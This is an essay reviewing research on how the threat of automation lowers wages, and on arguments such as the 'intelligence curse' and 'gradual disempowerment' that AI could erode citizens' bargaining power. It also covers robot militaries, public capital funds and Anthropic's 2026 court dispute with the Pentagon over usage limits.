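*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows why firms first automate jobs that pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a job pays $27 an hour and the worker could earn $20 elsewhere. That premium of 35 per cent is about the average the paper estimates for jobs lost to automation. If a machine can do the work for $24 an hour, the firm saves $3 by installing it, but the worker loses $7, so together they are $4 worse off. If the job had paid $20, the firm would not have installed the machine. The firm's saving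 exceeds the worker's loss only if the machine costs less than $20 an hour.

They tested this on American data from 1980 to 2016 for 500 groups of workers defined by education, age, sex and ethnic background. In the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell furthest behind between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's own pay range. Most of these workers were not rich. A typical case would be a welder without a degree who earned more than most men of his age and schooling. Workers at the bottom of each group had no wage premium to lose, and machines could not do some of the best jobs at the top.

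Automation explains an estimated 52 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Lower demand for the workers exposed to it accounts for 42 percentage points, and the loss of jobs that paid a wage premium accounts for the other 10. Automation's cost savings would have raised productivity by about 3 per cent over the whole period, but moving people into less productive jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain. Acemoglu says in Dizikes's *Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* (2026) that "you can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

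Rents can't be observed directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from pay gaps between similar workers, from how much people lose when they are laid off, and from how rarely people quit a job. Some of what looks like a rent may be skill that census data miss. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) followed Dutch workers from 2009 to 2020 and found that robots lowered the earnings and employment of people whose tasks the robots could do and helped their colleagues. But about half of the measured effects came from differences in the kind of people that robot-buying firms hired, even before they bought any robots.

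### How a threat lowers a wage

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model the premium is fixed, so workers can't save their jobs by accepting less, but in many workplaces they can. Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth $40 to the firm, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and they split the difference at $30. Then a supplier offers a machine that does the same work for $28 an hour. The firm will no longer pay a person more than $28, so the firm and the worker split the difference between $20 and $28 and settle at $24. The worker's pay has fallen by 20 per cent even though the firm hasn't bought the machine.

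| Hourly cost of the machine | Wage after bargaining | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| No machine exists | $30 | The worker |
| $36 | $28 | The worker |
| $28 | $24 | The worker |
| $22 | $21 | The worker |
| $18 | $20, in another job | The machine |

By the time the machine is cheap enough to install, the wage premium is gone, so the worker loses no further pay when laid off. A researcher who counted layoffs, or compared pay before and after them, would miss the whole loss. The loss comes from the wage ceiling in the theory of full automation, which applies while people still hold the jobs.

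A firm's threat to replace workers with machines strengthens its bargaining position only if the threat is credible. If a machine can do nine of a job's ten tasks but the tenth is essential, the firm still needs the person and can't easily pretend otherwise. A large installation cost also weakens the threat, at least until a competitor has paid it.

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared American occupations by how easily machines could do the work and found lower wages in the more automatable ones, even where firms had not automated. Additional experience also raised pay less in those occupations. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, perhaps because union members had a larger wage premium to lose.

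The evidence from German factories seems different. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) found that exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weak. Arnoud measures the wage, while Byambasuren measures the gap between the wage and what the worker adds to output. At an average German manufacturer, workers receive 79 cents of the last euro they add.

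If the union in the example holds out for $30, the firm installs the machine as soon as it costs less than $30. If the union accepts lower pay, its members keep their jobs until the machine costs less than $20. Cross-country evidence in the OECD paper *Automation and occupational wage trends* fits this trade-off. If American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in highly routine occupations might have kept up with pay in low-paid ones until 2015, but possibly with fewer people in the routine jobs.

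The threat of automation may also change how wages and unemployment move through booms and slumps. In a boom, workers can normally ask for higher wages because replacements are scarce. In the model in Leduc and Liu's *Automation, Bargaining Power* (2024), firms also have more reason to automate in a boom, so wages rise less than they otherwise would and unemployment swings more.

Lower wages protect jobs because they reduce what a firm saves by automating. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which wages fall almost to the cost of the AI. Workers keep their jobs in that case, so the economy could have nearly full employment even though people earn little and spend less.

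There is little sign so far that AI has weakened workers' bargaining power. In the American payroll data, employers of workers exposed to AI have hired fewer beginners but hardly changed base pay. But employers rarely cut the pay of people they already employ, so weaker bargaining power would probably show up first as smaller raises.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's *Intelligence Curse* (2025) extends the idea of being needed from workers to citizens. It starts from the premise that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers, employees and customers, and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. Drago and Laine expect that once AI can do nearly all work, people will no longer bring in that money and will pose less of a threat.

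AI could remove a government's financial reason to fund schooling, for example. Suppose it costs a government $100,000 to educate a child, and the education raises that person's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $150,000, a profit of $50,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $200,000, the government gets back only $60,000 and loses $40,000 on every child. Parents may want schools as much as ever, but they would have to press for them as voters, without the financial argument to support them.

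Drago and Laine compare such a government to that of an oil state, which can neglect its people because it lives on oil income. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that a shift towards the oil states' pattern of revenue would be a warning sign.

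Oil states differ greatly in how they treat people, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, whom they cite, argue that rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They put more hope in the example of Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil.

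The comparison with oil is the weakest step in Drago and Laine's argument. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find substantial evidence against the claim that oil makes governments less democratic. They think researchers mistook the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide rule. Drago and Laine could reply that AI would be worse than oil, because oil runs out and still needs some workers, which gives oil states a reason to develop their people. That may be right, but their argument would then rest on reasoning about incentives, with little support from the record of oil states.

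### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could be neglected without any ruler intending it. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because these systems have always needed people to run. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen the alternative. They expect both influences to weaken if AI takes over the work.

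States depend on their citizens for taxes, security forces and the application of law, and "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that AI could reduce this dependence. Police and soldiers come from the population and may refuse to shoot at it, a check that AI-run forces might remove. AI could also replace officials who use discretion when they apply the law, and laws that AI drafts and interprets could become too complicated for citizens to challenge. The paper argues that changes in the economy and the state can speed each other up. For example, a company that profits by replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for rules that make replacement easier. Firms and governments that want to keep people in charge of decisions may still give way, because they lose out to competitors that don't.

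Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, and consumer spending doubles from 70 to 140. People are then twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because their purchases steer only 14 per cent of what the economy produces. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford the basics.

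Deliberate control probably does not have to weaken as soon as people stop being useful. The vote has apparently protected pensioners, although neither employers nor armies need them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among children and neighbours who are needed, and that no democracy has had a population made up entirely of people the economy does not need. Competition between firms also matters less than it first appears, because a national law requiring human approval of certain decisions binds every firm in the country. Competition between states is harder to restrain, and is probably the strongest part of Kulveit and colleagues' case.

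### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Severini argues that a government rules by using its citizens' capacity for violence, which citizens can withdraw by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying. All three have happened during the war in Ukraine. Robots don't do any of these things, but a government that relies on robots needs the firms that design and update them, so Severini expects the power to refuse to pass from citizens to companies.

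Severini gives examples of militaries' dependence on private suppliers. Elon Musk denied Ukraine the use of Starlink, his company SpaceX's satellite internet service, in the waters off Crimea. During the 2026 war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon bargained over the subscription used to control American drones, and the price of each drone doubled. Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, grew from a $70 million contract to $1.5 billion, nearly $800 million of it for the data company Palantir. Suppliers increasingly hold the knowledge needed to change or even audit such software.

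A government could seize a firm it depends on. Severini thinks this would destroy most of what the government wanted, because a leading AI company's value lies in its staff's ability to keep inventing, and many of them would leave. The conclusion that this dependence will give firms political power is less secure. A government with several suppliers can play them off against each other, and Severini concedes that technology companies do not yet act together.

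*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, puts the same worry in historical context. Armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies, then firearms returned power to large numbers of ordinary people. Cheap smart weapons may end that period. Robot soldiers could carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse, and surveillance could make dissenters easy to find, so a government might safely ignore a mass protest.

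Readers of the essay objected that winning a battle is easier than governing afterwards. One argued that the hard part of an occupation is persuading people to accept the government, which robots do no better than riflemen. On this view, no number of robots can secure a mine against a hostile population unless the owner is willing to kill or expel everyone living nearby. Another reader answered that modern wars often aim only to wreck an enemy's factories and air defences, which doesn't require an occupation. But a government facing its own protesters still has to govern them afterwards.

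The disagreement is about whether a ruler needs the people as well as the territory. A hostile population can refuse to work, pay taxes or inform on rebels. This strongly constrains a ruler who lives off their labour, but it constrains one who needs only mines, power stations and data centres much less. The remaining constraints on that ruler are reluctance to order mass killing and the ability of someone in the chain of command to refuse. One reader also pointed out a gap in the historical account. Longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, but democracy did not spread among large states for roughly another three centuries.

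### What could preserve people's bargaining power

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post from July 2026, measures citizens' leverage by how much disruption they can cause when they stop cooperating. A strike has little force if machines can do the strikers' work, because production barely falls. But the O-ring model implies that production would fall sharply if people who still do an essential task went on strike. If a port runs on automated cranes and only 50 technicians can restart them, those 50 can stop the port more easily than 5,000 dockers could, because a small group can agree more easily. The technicians will probably also earn a large premium, which, by Acemoglu and Restrepo's reasoning, gives the port's owner a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

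Voters also keep their legal powers, whatever happens to their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues against Kulveit and colleagues that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute the gains from AI through wage supplements or a basic income. The vote outlasted the mass army, which supports this view.

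It is less clear that voters would use the power this way. *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews research on people whose jobs automation threatens and finds that they often turn to right-wing populist parties, many of which do not favour larger welfare payments. Compensation from the state has not reliably prevented this. If people want to be useful and respected as well as paid, a party that promises to bring back the old jobs may win more votes than one that offers payments. Productivity growth alone does not guarantee higher wages either. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes the early industrial period, when power looms displaced hand-weavers. Output per worker rose while wages stagnated, because workers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

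Owning capital can make up for no longer being needed as a worker, if ownership is wide enough. In a hypothetical economy, the poorer half of the population earns 20 per cent of all wages and owns 2 per cent of the capital. Automation then triples national income from 100 to 300 and cuts the labour share from 50 to 10 per cent. The last column shows the effect of adding a public fund that owns a fifth of all capital and pays everyone the same dividend.

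| Income of the poorer half | Before automation | After automation | After automation, with a public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Income from its own capital | 1 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Dividend from the fund | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Total | 11 | 11.4 | 37.3 |
| Share of national income | 11% | 3.8% | 12.4% |

Without the fund, the poorer half is slightly better off but has lost about two-thirds of its share, much as in relative disempowerment. With the fund, its income more than triples. Norway's oil fund, a real example, holds about $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, which at a 3 per cent return would pay each of them about $9,000 a year. But people can't withdraw a public fund the way they can withdraw their labour. It remains theirs only as long as the government obeys the law, so this kind of capital ownership also depends on the vote.

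### Who gains leverage in the transition

Before machines can do everything, they make some people more valuable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which some workers complement AI and others compete with it. The complementary workers gain because firms need them both to use AI and to build it. The other workers' wages fall with the price of the AI that can replace them.

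Ukraine's drone operators have leverage as a group because the army needs many of them and their work is dangerous. But basic training takes only three or four weeks, so an individual operator has little leverage, and software that lets one person run several machines will reduce the group's leverage too. One reader of the rifleman essay thought that if the decisive weapon turned out to be a small drone flown by a skilled young engineer, states would have to please a large class of such people, as Athens had to please the rowers of its warships. If it turned out to be a giant AI model, the reader thought, states would have to please perhaps a few hundred executives and investors and some tens of thousands of exceptional engineers.

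Engineers have already used this power. In 2018 Google left Project Maven after employees protested. The employees had leverage because other companies wanted to hire them, an advantage conscripts did not have. Engineers will keep that advantage only as long as AI companies can't replace them with AI.

### When a supplier refused the Pentagon

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon tested how much leverage a firm has over a state. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive,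 Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. American forces nevertheless used Claude during their strikes on Iran, which Severini takes as a sign of how indispensable private firms have become.

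Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that a supplier is a security risk if it can influence its models while the military is using them.

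On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had overturned panels that sided with the executive.

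As in the wage example, each side's strength depended on what it could do without the other. Anthropic had other customers, so it could refuse without going out of business. The Pentagon could turn to other AI companies, so it could do without Claude, though not immediately. Besides changing supplier, the Pentagon applied a label that bars contractors from using Claude in the department's systems, which a private customer could not do. If the ruling stands, the next company that considers refusing will have to take that risk into account, which is evidence against Severini's prediction that states must yield to their suppliers.

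The case also shows that a firm's refusal is a poor substitute for a soldier's. Anthropic's two limits covered things a conscript might have refused to do, but one company's executives chose them, and voters had no say. The limits protect citizens only if other capable suppliers insist on something similar. French soldiers won concessions in 1917 because men in about half of the army's divisions refused to attack at around the same time, whereas AI companies competing for the same contracts have a strong incentive to accept terms that a rival refuses.

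### When the military precedent would apply to the whole economy

As armies mechanized, they needed more people at first and fewer later, and the people they no longer wanted lost the bargaining power that came from being able to refuse to serve. Several things would have to be true for the same to happen to workers and citizens in general.

To replace people, AI and robots would have to take over the support work as well as the main task. This is closer to happening in offices, where AI already reviews AI-written code, than in trenches or repair shops.

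For people to lose their bargaining power, they would also have to lose their usefulness in every role at about the same time. When armies stopped conscripting men, those men were still needed as workers and taxpayers. If AI replaced office workers twenty years before robots replaced nurses and electricians, the people still in demand would keep some bargaining power, though they might not use it to help the others.

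Automation would leave people without an income only if a small group kept ownership of the machines. If a country taxed AI heavily or held a large share of it in a public fund, its people could still have money to spend even if nobody needed to employ them.

Finally, the people who control the machines would have to be able to ignore an election. Ending conscription did not give any government that ability, because its soldiers, police and tax officials were still people who could refuse an unlawful order. The precedent would apply fully only if a few people could direct the armed forces, the police and the tax system without anyone else's cooperation.
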